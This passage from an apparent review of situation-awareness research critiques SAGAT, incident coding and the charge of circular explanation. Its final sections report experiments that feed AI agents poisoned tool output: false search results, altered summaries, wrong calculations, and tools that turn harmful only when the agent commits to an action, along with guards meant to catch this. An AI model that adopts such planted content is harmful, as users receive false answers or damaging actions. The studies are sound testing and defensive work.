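A useful measure should be sensitive, meaning that its scores differ when SA differs, for example between a clear display and a confusing one. Endsley estimated sensitivity as the percentage of studies in which the measure detected a difference that the researchers had reason to expect. The figures below come from Endsley's meta-analysis, some of them as Moens and colleagues report them.

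| Measure | Studies that detected the expected difference |
|---|---|
| SAGAT, all 152 studies | 85.5% |
| SAGAT, the 64 studies that ran it as intended | 94% |
| Real-time probes | 73% |
| SPAM | 64% |
| SACRI, the control-room version of SAGAT (4 studies) | 75% |
| QUASA (6 studies) | 67% |

The 94% that people usually quote for SAGAT covers only studies in which researchers froze the scenario while it was running, tested enough people, and analysed the answers by question or by SA level. In many other studies, researchers asked questions only at the end, froze the task only once or twice, or added all the answers into one total. The figure for SAGAT as people actually use it is 85.5%, still well above SPAM's 64%. The figures for control rooms and for QUASA are based on so few studies that one different result would change them a great deal.

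The gap between 85.5% and 94% is another reason to keep the answers separate, because a display that only helps pilots judge altitude may not visibly change a total over 30 questions.

But separate analysis also gives researchers more chances to find a significant difference by chance alone. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, point out that Endsley's method counted a measure as successful if a study contained at least one statistically significant difference. If a researcher compares two equally good displays on 20 independent questions, using the usual 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one question will show a "significant" difference. Part of the 94% could have arisen this way. Bakdash and colleagues did not examine the sensitivity figures in detail, and they accept that counting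 studies may be the only option when papers report only whether a result was significant.

The definition also has a weakness that better statistics wouldn't fix, because researchers usually have no independent proof that SA differed between the conditions. If a new display doesn't improve anyone's SA, SAGAT scores should stay the same, but the definition counts that result as a failure of SAGAT. Edgar and colleagues avoided this problem for QASA by using a hidden rule change.

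Moens and colleagues judge SAGAT to be the best-supported measure and recommend it as current best practice, but they note that the evidence for its validity comes from Endsley's own reviews. Those reviews cover more than 200 studies by many different teams, though Endsley chose the studies and did the scoring. They add that published studies may have used better questions than people usually write. SAGAT has no standard questionnaire, so evidence that it worked in a cockpit with carefully chosen questions may not carry over to a new task with new questions.

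There is much less evidence on reliability, meaning whether the measure gives consistent results. One study of nursing students found internal consistency between 0.37 and 0.72, which is poor to acceptable by the usual standards. The reviews contain no reliability evidence for real-time probes or for the variants of SAGAT. As with the fire test, low internal consistency may not be a fault in itself.

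### Predicting performance

If SA matters, people who have more of it should generally perform better. Researchers usually measure this relationship with a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in performance that is associated with SA. Endsley's meta-analysis found that SAGAT and SPAM predicted performance equally well. She reports that 89% of studies found objective SA measures to be predictive, with an average correlation of 0.46. That would be about 21% of the variation, which is a lot for a psychological measure.

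Bakdash and colleagues, psychologists who mostly worked for the US Army's research laboratory, checked the papers and objected to two steps in the calculation.

In the first step, Endsley gave each paper a score of 1 for an SA measure if it reported at least one significant positive correlation with performance, however many correlations it had tested. Most papers tested several. Bakdash and colleagues calculated the effect of this rule, assuming a true correlation of 0.29 and 24 participants per study, the median in their set. A single test would be significant 41% of the time, but the chance of at least one significant result in three tests would be 79%. By the same formula, the chance with four tests is 88%, close to the 89% success rate that Endsley reported. That rate is therefore compatible with a modest correlation that most individual tests would fail to detect.

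In the second step, Endsley averaged only the correlations that were significant or close to it. This sets a minimum for the average. With 24 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant in a one-tailed test, and about 0.27 to count as nearly significant. Even if SA had no connection with performance, the few correlations that met the cutoff by chance would average more than 0.27.

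Bakdash and colleagues then recalculated the average from 38 of Endsley's 46 papers, using all 241 correlations that the papers reported in detail. More than half of these were not statistically significant. The average fell from 0.46 to 0.29, a correlation that accounts for about 8% of the variation. They estimated that 92% of the correlations were below Endsley's average. Their 95% prediction interval, the range in which a further study's result would probably fall, was −0.19 to 0.66.

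Even 0.29 may be too high. In 14 of the papers, Bakdash and colleagues counted 139 further correlations that the researchers tested but did not report in detail, often noting only that they were not significant. Ten papers treated repeated measurements of the same people as if they came from different people. But the recalculation was a check on Endsley's method and did not include a new search of the literature.

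Bakdash (2021) and five co-authors carried out that search and collected 678 correlations between SA and performance from 77 papers, covering ten SA measures. The average correlation was 0.26, with a plausible range for individual results from −0.15 to 0.60. They concluded that SA is on average a weak guide to performance, and that training or equipment that improves SA may not meaningfully improve performance.

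Endsley replied in *Human factors and ergonomics* (Endsley and Sasangohar, 2025), a response to an article that had described human factors as a fading discipline. She and Sasangohar argue that Bakdash and colleagues ignore the logical connections between particular aspects of SA and particular aspects of performance. Endsley made the same point in 2021 to justify her method, writing, "Not all SA is relevant to all performance measures."

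This argument has some merit. Knowing a storm's position should help a pilot avoid it, but not land more smoothly. If researchers correlate every measure with every other and a meta-analysis averages the results, it combines pairings that make sense with pairings that don't. An average correlation of 0.26 could therefore conceal some strong relationships.

But Endsley used significance to decide which pairings were relevant. That is a mistake, because it discards pairings that make sense but show no correlation, and those are evidence against the theory. A fair test would specify, before anyone sees the data, which facts a person needs for each action, and then average the correlations for all those pairings. Endsley and Sasangohar repeat the figure of 0.46 without answering this objection. Until someone runs such a test, the averages that include all the reported results are the better estimate.

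*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies from 2000 to 2024, also found that SA was moderately and positively associated with task performance. Of the seven factors it linked to SA, the type of task had the strongest association. Moens and colleagues report that SAGAT scores did not significantly predict performance in sport, possibly because physical ability matters so much there.

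Probes can still help diagnose a failure when the correlation between probe scores and outcomes is modest. Decisions and luck also affect outcomes, so the correlation would be well below 1 even if the probes were perfect. If a pilot says that the gap between two storms is open, and flies into it when it is closed, her answer is relevant to that accident whatever the average across pilots. But because the correlation is modest, a low overall score doesn't show that poor SA caused a failure. To show that, an investigator would have to correct the false belief and see whether the person then acted differently.

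### Hazards that last seconds

SAGAT was developed for tasks that unfold over minutes. According to the instructions that Moens and colleagues collected from the literature, a scenario should run uninterrupted for the first few minutes and then have at least two or three freezes, three to six minutes apart. But a car braking ahead can lead to a crash in a few seconds, so a researcher can usually freeze such an event only once, and the result depends heavily on when the freeze comes.

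Much of the driving research concerns take-overs. Some automated cars let the driver read or send messages, then ask the driver to take control when the car meets something it can't handle. Studies commonly give the driver about eight seconds to take over. The driver starts with little idea of what is on the road and has to work it out in that time.

Lu (2020), in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, measured how quickly people become aware of the traffic around them. Thirty-four people watched clips of simulated traffic lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. After each clip, they placed cars on a view of the road from above and indicated whether each was faster or slower than their own. Their knowledge of how many cars were around them improved with longer clips and levelled off between 7 and 12 seconds. Freezing a simulation after three seconds would therefore interrupt a driver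 who was still looking around, and a low score would be due more to the timing of the freeze than to the driver.

In a second experiment with 32 people, some clips showed a car ahead slowing to a stop. The hazard affected how well people reconstructed the scene only in the one-second clips, where they did worse because they looked at the car ahead and neglected the rear-view mirror. A driver with only one second to look should arguably look at the car ahead, but a score that counts every car equally records this as a loss of SA.

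Lu also asked people to choose between braking, swerving left or right, and doing nothing. After seeing nine seconds of a hazardous scene, they chose correctly only 75% of the time. More viewing time should have improved their picture of the traffic very little by then, which suggests that some of the errors came from deciding what to do. However, the reconstruction task mainly tested whether people knew where the cars were and how fast they were moving, so someone who placed every car correctly could still have misjudged whether there was room to swerve.

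*The validity of the SAGAT-questionnaire* (Uhrmeister, 2013), a student thesis at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, tested SAGAT on an even shorter time scale. Participants saw a simulated driving situation for 1.25, 1.75 or 2.25 seconds and then answered SAGAT questions. A longer look should give better SA, so a valid questionnaire should give higher scores. An earlier study had found the reverse, perhaps because of a faulty design. Uhrmeister found significantly higher scores at 2.25 seconds. This supports the questionnaire's validity, but only weakly, since scores on an ordinary memory test would also rise with a longer look.

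#### Weighting the questions

A driver who takes over from automation and is about to change lanes needs to know about the car alongside but can ignore the colour of a billboard. An ordinary SAGAT total gives questions about both equal weight. Schwindt, von Graevenitz and Abendroth (2023), in *Situational Awareness in the Context of Automated Driving*, tested whether weighting the questions by importance would better predict how well drivers took over. This is close to the test needed in the dispute between Endsley and Bakdash, because the researchers fixed the weights without looking at the drivers' performance.

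The researchers gathered possible questions from earlier studies, 56 for a scenario with roadworks and 62 for one with an accident. In an online survey, 78 people rated how important each piece of information was for taking over safely. The researchers then chose 21 questions for each scenario, mixing important and unimportant ones.

Thirty-two drivers sat in a simulator and read on a phone or tablet while the car drove itself for about ten minutes. They then got a request to take over, with a countdown on the head-up display. Just before the countdown ended, the researchers froze the simulation and asked the questions. The simulation then resumed, and the drivers had to steer through the hazard.

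Drivers seemed to look for what mattered. In the roadworks scenario, they typically answered 71% of the most important questions correctly but only 14% of the least important ones. But neither the weighted nor the unweighted total score correlated with any measure of how well they took over.

The result is disappointing for SAGAT, but Schwindt and colleagues suggest that the scenarios may have been too easy, the performance measures unsuitable or the sample too small. The sample was only 32 people, and a study of that size would miss a true correlation of 0.26 about 70% of the time on any one measure.

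The freeze may also have spoiled the test. The questions could take up to six minutes, and the researchers assumed that a break of this length would not affect performance, based on Endsley's work with longer tasks. Here the drivers saw the hazard for a few seconds, then spent minutes answering questions about lanes and nearby vehicles before they had to act. A driver who had missed the car alongside could have realised during the break that it might be there, so what drivers knew when they took the wheel may have differed from what the questions measured.

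Schwindt and colleagues found correlations for some individual questions. Drivers who knew there was a vehicle beside or behind them took over earlier. Those who knew which lanes the roadworks affected took over later, perhaps because they realised they had nothing complicated to do. Both results are plausible, but they could easily be noise. The researchers tested 21 questions against eight measures of performance, which makes up to 168 tests in each scenario. About eight of those would be significant by chance, and the paper reports four in one scenario and three in the other.

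In a further simulator study, Lu changed what 41 drivers attended to. Twelve seconds before a pedestrian crossing, the car sometimes issued a request to monitor the road, followed by a request to take over only if pedestrians crossed. Drivers who got the earlier request looked at the road and handled the take-over better than when the take-over request came alone. This is more direct evidence that attention matters than a correlation would be, although the early request also gave drivers time to prepare to brake.

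### Eye movements as an alternative

An eye tracker can record where a driver looks without stopping the car or asking questions. This appeals especially to driving researchers, who cannot pause traffic on a real road. In *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment*, De Winter, Eisma, Cabrall and colleagues (2018) proposed measuring SA by comparing a person's eye movements with what is happening in the task at each moment.

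In their experiment, which did not involve driving, 86 people watched a screen with six dials for about ten minutes and pressed the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. Every 90 seconds the screen went blank, and participants wrote down the state of the dials on paper. The researchers scored eye movements as the percentage of threshold crossings during which the person glanced at the relevant dial. They compared this score and the written answers with the percentage of crossings that the person detected.

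People with higher eye-movement scores detected many more crossings (the correlation across individuals was 0.78). The freeze scores were low and only weakly related to performance. De Winter and colleagues concluded that eye movements measure SA more effectively than freezes.

The comparison is biased towards the eye tracker, though. Participants could hardly detect a crossing without looking at the dial, and the eye-movement score covered the same crossings as the performance score. The freezes tested knowledge of the dials at a handful of other moments. Knowing where a pointer stood when the screen went blank does little to help someone catch a crossing a minute later, so even a perfect measure of that knowledge might have predicted performance poorly. The freezes also came at regular intervals, so participants could prepare for them.

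The figure of 0.78 also describes people's averages over the whole session. For individual crossings, the correlation between looking at the dial and detecting the crossing was 0.31. This lower figure is the relevant one for an investigator who wants to know why somebody missed a particular warning.

The wider evidence on eye tracking is mixed. Moens and colleagues describe a review in which ten studies compared eye movements with SAGAT or one of its variants, and four found a significant correlation for at least one eye measure. Eye movements also change with workload and emotion, and lighting can interfere with the equipment outside the laboratory. Several reviewers make the more basic objection that eye tracking captures only Level 1 of SA, because a person can look at something without understanding it.

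If an operator looks at a status page showing "Backup complete", an eye tracker records the backup as checked, whether or not the page is true or the operator believes it. The eye tracker can also show whether the operator looked at the log line about the failed backup, without drawing attention to that line. But researchers have to ask the operator to find out what the operator made of the line.

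## Incident reports sorted by level, and the charge of circular explanation

Investigators can't freeze a real flight and question the pilot, so they usually work from reports written after the event. Endsley devised a scheme for sorting these reports by the level of SA at which the error arose. A coder reads each report and decides whether the operator's perception (Level 1), understanding (Level 2) or forecast (Level 3) went wrong. Each level has a list of more specific causes.

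*Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload* (Endsley and Rodgers, 1997) summarises the early results. Endsley applied the scheme to major airline accidents involving pilot error and found a problem with SA in 88% of them. Of these, 72% involved Level 1, 22% Level 2 and 6% Level 3.

In 1996, Jones and Endsley applied it to 146 incidents that pilots and air traffic controllers had voluntarily reported to NASA. Every incident involved a reported problem with SA, so the results can't show how often poor SA contributes to incidents in general. The figures for the 33 incidents involving controllers follow.

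| Level | Share of SA errors | Causes, as a share of the errors at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | Did not monitor or observe the information (51.5%), information not available (18.2%), forgot it (18.2%), hard to detect (6.1%), misperceived it (6.1%) |
| 2 | 19% | Poor mental model (22.2%), wrong mental model (22.2%), relied too much on what usually happens (22.2%), other (33.3%) |
| 3 | 12% | Assumed that current trends would continue (33.3%), other (66.7%) |

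The percentages fit a total of 48 errors, with 33 at Level 1, nine at Level 2 and six at Level 3. Some of the percentages are therefore based on very few errors, since 22.2% of the Level 2 errors is two errors. The low share at Level 3 doesn't show that controllers forecast well, because a controller who never noticed an aircraft had no chance to misjudge its path.

Researchers still sort reports this way. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* applies Endsley's scheme to hospital incidents. Flight Safety Foundation's *Situationally Unaware* describes a November 2024 US government study of 155 reports on air ambulance helicopters. The researchers cited situational awareness more often than any other human factor.

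### Fourteen errors replayed

Written reports leave out most of what was on the operator's screen. Mark Rodgers of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) helped develop a system that replays recorded radar data in sync with the radio conversations. He and Endsley used it to study 14 cases at the Atlanta control centre in which a controller let aircraft come closer together than the rules allow (known as operational errors).

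Twenty controllers from the centre each watched three replays of the ten minutes before an error. The researchers froze each replay two minutes before the error and again when it happened. The controllers knew there would be freezes, but nobody told them when the freezes or the error would occur. At each freeze, they marked the aircraft on an empty map and answered questions about them, including which pairs were too close or soon would be.

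On average, the watchers reported 67% of the aircraft. They gave the right altitude for 60% of those and the right speed for 28%. They identified only 23% of the aircraft that had not finished carrying out an instruction. They reported a smaller share of the aircraft when there were more of them.

Four people watched each of the 14 replayed errors, for a total of 56 viewings. They named the pair of aircraft involved in only six viewings at the first freeze, and in 47 at the moment of the error. Even then, at least one of the four missed the pair in eight of the replays. Endsley and Rodgers concluded that many of the situations would have caused trouble for other trained controllers too.

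That conclusion is reasonable but needs some caution. Some of the mistaken instructions may have come in the last two minutes, leaving little to predict at the first freeze. Watching traffic is also different from controlling it. In an earlier study, trainees controlling simulated traffic gave the right altitude 73% of the time and the right speed 53% of the time.

A more serious gap is that the researchers replayed no uneventful periods, so the study can't show that awareness was worse before errors than at other times. The watchers' answers did not differ significantly between the two freezes, although they rated the workload higher at the moment of the error.

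Two raters also sorted the 14 errors by SA level, using the official reports, the replays and the watchers' comments. They found a Level 1 problem in nine errors, Level 2 in three and Level 3 in four, counting two errors at two levels. In one case, the sector contained only two aircraft, which came too close because they were climbing or closing at different rates. The raters called this a failure to project. The probe answers support this judgment, because all four watchers reported both aircraft at the first freeze and none foresaw the conflict.

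Other classifications look more arbitrary. When a controller expected an aircraft to descend faster than it did, the raters put the error at Level 2, on the grounds that the controller relied too much on what usually happens. But the error is also a wrong forecast, much like the one they put at Level 3. Endsley and Rodgers give no figure for how often the two raters agreed.

### What a coder can know

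Coding incident reports can establish what information was available and which circumstances recur. Five of the 14 Atlanta errors involved a controller whose attention was on other aircraft, which is useful when designing a warning. But to learn whether distraction makes errors more likely, researchers would also need to know how often controllers are distracted when nothing goes wrong.

Woods and Cook give an example from aviation in *Perspectives on Human Error*. In 1947, after military investigators had blamed crashes on pilot error, Fitts and Jones studied how pilots used their cockpits. They found that pilots fairly often misread instruments and operated the wrong controls because of the cockpit's design. The pilots usually caught these mistakes in time, so someone who read only the crash reports would have missed most of them.

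Coding incident reports is least reliable for establishing what the person believed. Endsley and Rodgers acknowledge that reports often contain too little information to determine why an error occurred, and that the interviews used to compile them may be incomplete or biased. In the backup case, a coder can't tell from the agent's actions whether it overlooked the log line (Level 1) or assumed that somebody had since rerun the job (Level 2). The same problem arises when a language model diagnoses failures from transcripts.

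The coder also knows how the incident ended. In experiments that Woods and Cook describe, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff told people about a historical event and asked them to estimate how likely various outcomes had been. He gave some groups an outcome, different for each group, and asked them to ignore it. They still rated that outcome as more likely than did people who had not heard it. This effect, called hindsight bias, persists even when researchers warn people about it. People also overestimate what others knew beforehand and misremember what they knew themselves.

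A related effect, outcome bias, is the tendency to judge the quality of a decision by its result. In a 1991 study, anaesthesiologists read descriptions of identical care that differed only in the patient's outcome. They consistently rated the care substandard when the outcome was bad and acceptable when it was neutral.

Hindsight probably makes a warning sign look more noticeable than it was, so a coder may blame the operator for not monitoring information that was actually hard to detect. In the controllers' incidents, Jones and Endsley attributed 17 errors to failure to monitor information and only two to information that was hard to detect. Hindsight bias may account for part of that gap. Giving some coders the same reports with harmless endings could test this. The answers from the Atlanta replays are less open to this objection, at least at the first freeze, because the watchers gave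 them before the error had happened.

### How the explanation becomes circular

Sarter and Woods complained that "situational awareness" had become a "ubiquitous phrase" that people used intuitively, without an accepted definition. *Situation Awareness and Team Performance* quotes them just after citing a review of more than 200 aviation mishaps that named lack of SA as the leading cause. If the term is loose enough, people can apply it to almost any mishap.

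Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, makes a more precise objection. He accepts SA as a description of something that researchers should investigate, such as a pilot who seems not to know where she is. He objects to treating it as a thing inside the pilot's head that causes her errors, because the explanation can then become circular. Applied to an incident report, the reasoning goes like this:

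1. The operator made an error, although a fact that would have warned her was available.
2. Someone who was aware of that fact would not have made the error.
3. So the operator was not aware of it, which means that she had lost SA.
4. She made the error because she had lost SA.

The only evidence for step 3 is the error, so step 4 explains the error by a state that nobody has observed separately. Inferring a cause from its effect is often legitimate. A doctor may suspect an infection because a patient has a fever, but can then order a blood test, whereas the coder usually has no comparable way to check the inferred state.

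Step 2 is also doubtful, because people sometimes know the relevant fact and still decide badly. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* assumes that accurate SA is necessary for correct decisions and actions, and infers that errors probably often come from incorrect SA. That doesn't follow from the assumption alone, because even if poor SA always led to errors, many errors could have other causes.

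Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, argues in *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015) that saying an operator lost situation awareness (SA) means only that "we know more about the situation now" than the operator did then. He cites the airline crew who took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in an accident that killed 49 people. US investigators attributed it partly to complacency and lost SA. Following Flach, Dekker objects that such accounts use complacency to explain the loss of SA and then cite the loss of SA as proof of complacency.

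Saying that the Lexington crew "lost SA" rules out that they knowingly used the wrong runway, but it doesn't explain why they thought they were on the right one. Dekker also worries about the consequences of the label, and describes a criminal case in which prosecutors argued that an operator who had "lost situation awareness" was therefore negligent.

### Folk models and the replies

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, extend the criticism to other concepts in the field. They say a folk model has three faults. It replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, no evidence could refute it, and people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover. Their main example is the complacency that automation supposedly causes. They propose that researchers focus less on uncertain states of mind and more on characteristics of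 people's performance.

Endsley's definition of SA does better than complacency on the first count because her levels lead to specific questions with right and wrong answers. The proposed remedy would also lose information about why the agent acted. An investigator could record that the agent never opened the backup folder before deleting the originals, without speculating about what it believed, but that record would not distinguish an agent that misread the status page from one that trusted it.

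In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens rejected critics' charge that SA is an unfalsifiable folk concept and concluded that it helps explain and predict how people perform with complex systems. Endsley argued in 2015 that criticisms of her model came from misunderstanding it.

The best support for their position is that researchers can measure SA before the outcome and independently of it. A pilot who answers a probe wrongly in a simulator has a gap in her SA at that moment, whether or not the flight then goes badly. Researchers can then test whether people with better SA perform better, and could find no relationship, which would be impossible if the claim were circular. The correlations they have found are modest.

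This answers Flach's objection for experiments with probes, but not for incident reports, because nobody questioned the operators before the incidents. Other researchers have validated SAGAT in simulators, but that doesn't show what a particular controller believed on a particular day. The Atlanta study is an intermediate case, because its probes were separate from the errors but the people who answered them had not made the errors. If all four watchers missed a conflict, the original controller could easily have missed it too, but if three of the four saw it, we can't infer much about what the original controller saw.

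Hindsight can also affect which questions an investigator asks. Endsley and Rodgers took their questions from an earlier analysis of what controllers need to know. If an investigator asks an agent about one line in a log because she already knows the line mattered, she is using the outcome to decide what counts as good SA. She can reduce this problem by choosing the questions in advance and asking them in successful runs too.

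### Awareness spread across a system

Salmon, Stanton and their colleagues agree with Dekker that treating the operator as a broken part is a mistake. But they would keep the concept of SA and apply it to the whole system of people and equipment. They call this distributed SA. In their account, awareness arises from the way people and tools exchange information, and no single person needs to know everything. *Broken components versus broken systems* replies to Dekker from this position, arguing that systems rather than people lose SA.

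When a display is false, an investigator using this approach examines the path between the actual state and the decision. At Three Mile Island, she would ask why the control panel had no direct indication of the valve's position. In the backup case, before blaming the agent's reading of the status page, she would ask why the page was undated and why the agent could delete the originals without checking the copy.

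This is a sensible way to find things to fix, and some of the fixes would protect every agent that uses the server. But "the system lost SA" is as circular as "the pilot lost SA" if the accident is the only evidence for it. An investigator can avoid the circularity by checking the parts separately, for example comparing the status page with the backups over several ordinary weeks.

Endsley objects that a display contains data but is not aware of anything. She also warns that, on the distributed view, SA would seem sufficient whenever the right information is somewhere in the system. By that standard, the backup system had good SA because the log recorded the failure, yet the recordings were lost.

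Supporters of the systems view reply that the investigator has misunderstood it, because awareness comes from how the parts work together, and unused information in a log would not be enough. That is a fair answer, but it means she still has to find out how the agent interpreted the log line, because the log's contents can't show whether the agent used it.

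## Experiments that plant false cues

An experimenter who plants a false cue knows what it showed, when it appeared and what the true state was, whereas an accident investigator has to work out afterwards which cues were false and how the operator interpreted them. The experimenter can therefore count how often people or agents follow the false cue, and check whether a language model that reads the transcript attributes the failure to the right step.

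The count means little without a comparison. Suppose an agent in the backup case deletes the recordings in 60 of 100 runs when the status page wrongly shows "Backup complete". If it also deletes them in 55 of 100 runs when the page correctly shows "Backup failed", the false page made little difference. In a matched run, experimenters therefore keep the task, instructions and tools the same and change only the cue. Some also add runs with no status page as a baseline.

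### Controllers given misinformation

People can read every instrument correctly and still misunderstand the situation because they interpret the readings using a mental picture that is already wrong. Human-factors researchers call this a representational error. The shift supervisor at Three Mile Island made one when he attributed the hot drain pipe to leftover heat. In Endsley's terms, this is a Level 2 failure, and it is hard to correct because people interpret any new evidence using the same picture.

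In *Reducing Situation Awareness Errors in Air Traffic Control*, Jones (1997) deliberately induced situation awareness errors by giving controllers misinformation in a realistic simulation. The controllers then received cues that indicated the mistake. These cues differed in how they related to the controller's schema, a stored pattern of what normally goes together in a familiar situation.

Jones compared "bizarre" cues with "irrelevant" ones, and the presence of something unexpected with the absence of something expected. In the backup case, an operator wrongly believes that last night's backup finished. A bizarre cue clashes with that belief, such as a backup folder that shrank overnight. An irrelevant cue has no place in her idea of how backups work, such as an odd job number that only a specialist would connect with a failed run. For the second comparison, the unexpected event could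 be a warning email, and the missing one could be the usual confirmation.

Bizarre cues affected the controllers' SA more than irrelevant ones. Jones found no difference between unexpected cues and missing expected ones, and emphasised that these errors are hard to prevent. Jones and Endsley (2000), in *Overcoming representational errors in complex environments*, describe the same two hypotheses, kind of simulation and pattern of results, so it is safer to treat the two papers as reports of one experiment than to count one as a replication of the other. Jones and Endsley suggest that designers emphasise the kinds of information that operators are naturally less inclined to respond to.

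The backup agent's log line, one among two hundred, is probably information of that kind. The controllers' results suggest that making contrary evidence available may not be enough to correct an operator's picture of the situation, and that evidence which plainly conflicts with that picture is more likely to work.

### Feedback that is worse than none

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, tested whether an agent does worse with misleading evidence from a tool than with no evidence at all. They kept the agent's prompt, permitted actions and step limit the same, and varied only whether the tool returned correct evidence, misleading evidence or none.

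Most of the tests used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia page, and FEVER, in which the agent decides whether evidence supports a claim. The HotpotQA scores are F1, which measures how much the answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer, from 0 to 100. The other scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Model | Correct evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence |
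|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| FEVER | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 |
| School maths with a calculator | Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

In every row, the agent did worse with misleading evidence than with no evidence. These are old models, and newer ones may resist misleading evidence better, but GPT-4o was by far the strongest of the three and its performance fell the most on HotpotQA.

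The misleading passages in the table's HotpotQA and FEVER rows came from pages other than the one the agent had asked for. When Zhang and colleagues instead gave Qwen2.5-7B wrong passages on the same topic as the question, it scored 9.5, still well below the 22.3 it reached with no evidence. When only the early evidence was misleading and later searches worked normally, it recovered to 39.1. Persistent errors did far more damage than early ones the agent could correct. Corrupting only the first search result caused much of the damage to Qwen2.5-7B, whereas GPT-4o coped well with one bad result and failed when all the results were bad.

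The agents could have got these low scores without believing anything false. A passage about the wrong person may be true. An agent that recognises it as useless and keeps searching until it runs out of steps scores zero, just like an agent that takes its answer from the passage. Something similar may have happened on FEVER, where Llama-3.1-8B got 3.1% right, while guessing among the three possible verdicts would get about a third right. The model may often have answered that there was not enough information, a sensible response to irrelevant passages.

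Telling the agent to be sceptical helped only modestly. When it had to search again to verify the evidence, it often fell back on its own answer, which helps only if the model knows the subject. Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.9 on HotpotQA without evidence, so rejecting every bad passage would have barely improved its score.

### Corrupted searches, summaries and calculations

An experimenter can directly count how often an agent accepts a false cue by planting a specific false answer and checking whether the agent repeats it to the user. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) did this with 14 models and three tools in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*.

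The first tool was web search, which the agents used to answer 418 factual questions. The researchers had a language model rewrite the real search results so that a false answer fitted naturally into the text. For a question about the German chancellor, the plausible false answer was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. Many of the planted answers were stale cues like this one, which had once been true.

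The second tool was a sub-agent, another language model that summarised documents for the agent. The researchers replaced one main claim in each summary with a false one. In a summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, they wrote that the Transformer uses convolution instead of attention. The third tool was a code executor, which ran the agent's programs for 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied or divided each printed number by a factor of up to two, and reversed its sign in half of the problems.

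The adoption rate is how often the planted content appeared in the agent's final answer. The override rate is the same figure for only those items that the model answered correctly in at least two of three attempts without the tool.

| Tool | Average adoption rate | Average override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

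The override rate is the fairer measure because an agent has good reason to trust a tool on matters the agent knows nothing about. In an extreme case, the agents received only a sub-agent's summary of a paper published after the model's training, so they had nothing to consult that would have exposed the false claim. By Pew's standard, the failure was in the information supplied to the agents.

Even the override rate can count sensible behavior as a failure. A model whose training data names one chancellor may reasonably defer to a newer search result that names another. But the models also gave up correct answers more than half the time on facts that never change. All 14 correctly answered that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered search results.

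The agents adopted implausible content less often. When search results gave an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, the agents adopted it 12.6% of the time. They adopted 24.5% of the calculator results that were wrong by a factor of between two and about a hundred.

Most of the 14 models are small or inexpensive. Yang and colleagues also ran part of the search test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These stronger models did better on average but still adopted the false answer about half the time, with override rates between 33% and 40%.

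For arithmetic, six models adopted 40.2% of the wrong numbers that came from the code executor, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output. The set-ups also differed in which tools the agent could use, so the source of the output may not explain the whole difference. There was no such drop for search results. Still, a model's response to a false document pasted by the user may not show how it would respond to false output from its tools.

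#### More sceptical or more discerning

Yang and colleagues tried to reduce adoption by changing the instructions they gave six models. In one version, they instructed the models to compare tool results with their internal knowledge. In another, they instructed them to verify conflicting results with further tool calls. They also measured accuracy when the search results were correct, which allows a rough signal detection analysis like the one used in QASA. The table treats correct answers as hits and adopted false answers as false alarms.

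| Instruction | Correct answers when results were accurate | False answers adopted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 75.4% | 0.88 | −1.13 |
| Compare with own knowledge | 90.9% | 67.6% | 0.88 | −0.90 |
| Verify conflicts | 94.2% | 70.0% | 1.05 | −1.05 |

The instruction to compare reduced adoption most but did not change d′. This suggests that the models became more reluctant to accept anything, true or false, and no better at telling the two apart. The instruction to verify, which sends the agent to get more evidence, improved discrimination slightly.

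The analysis is rough because it pools six models and a model can answer correctly without relying on the search result. The pattern also varies by task. With the sub-agent's summaries, the instruction to compare raised d′ from about 0.75 to 0.90. Still, the analysis shows why an evaluator needs the clean runs, since someone who looked only at the adoption rates would have chosen the instruction that merely made the search agents more suspicious.

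### Untrustworthy tools and disrupted screens

In the experiments so far, the false cue appears in a particular result. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied tools that behave normally while an agent tries them out and cause harm only when the agent commits to a consequential action (*Trust No Tool*). The tool's record of good behaviour misleads the agent, and no single message need look suspicious.

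Yan and colleagues' benchmark has 1,970 episodes with matched safe controls, which closely resemble them in task and appearance but end in a safe action. Without the controls, a guard that blocked everything would look perfect because it would never let a harmful action through. Each guard starts with a score of 100 and loses two points for each percentage point of harmful actions it allows and 1.5 for each percentage point of safe actions it blocks, with a minimum of zero. A guard that either allows or blocks everything therefore scores zero.

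The best version of the guard allowed 4.2% of harmful actions and blocked 5.0% of safe ones, for a score of about 84. It considered both the proposed action and the tool's behavior over the whole interaction. Its score fell to 56.9 on unfamiliar kinds of episode, so it had partly learned features specific to its training cases. These results are for guards that check an agent's actions, so they don't establish how often an unguarded agent would be deceived.

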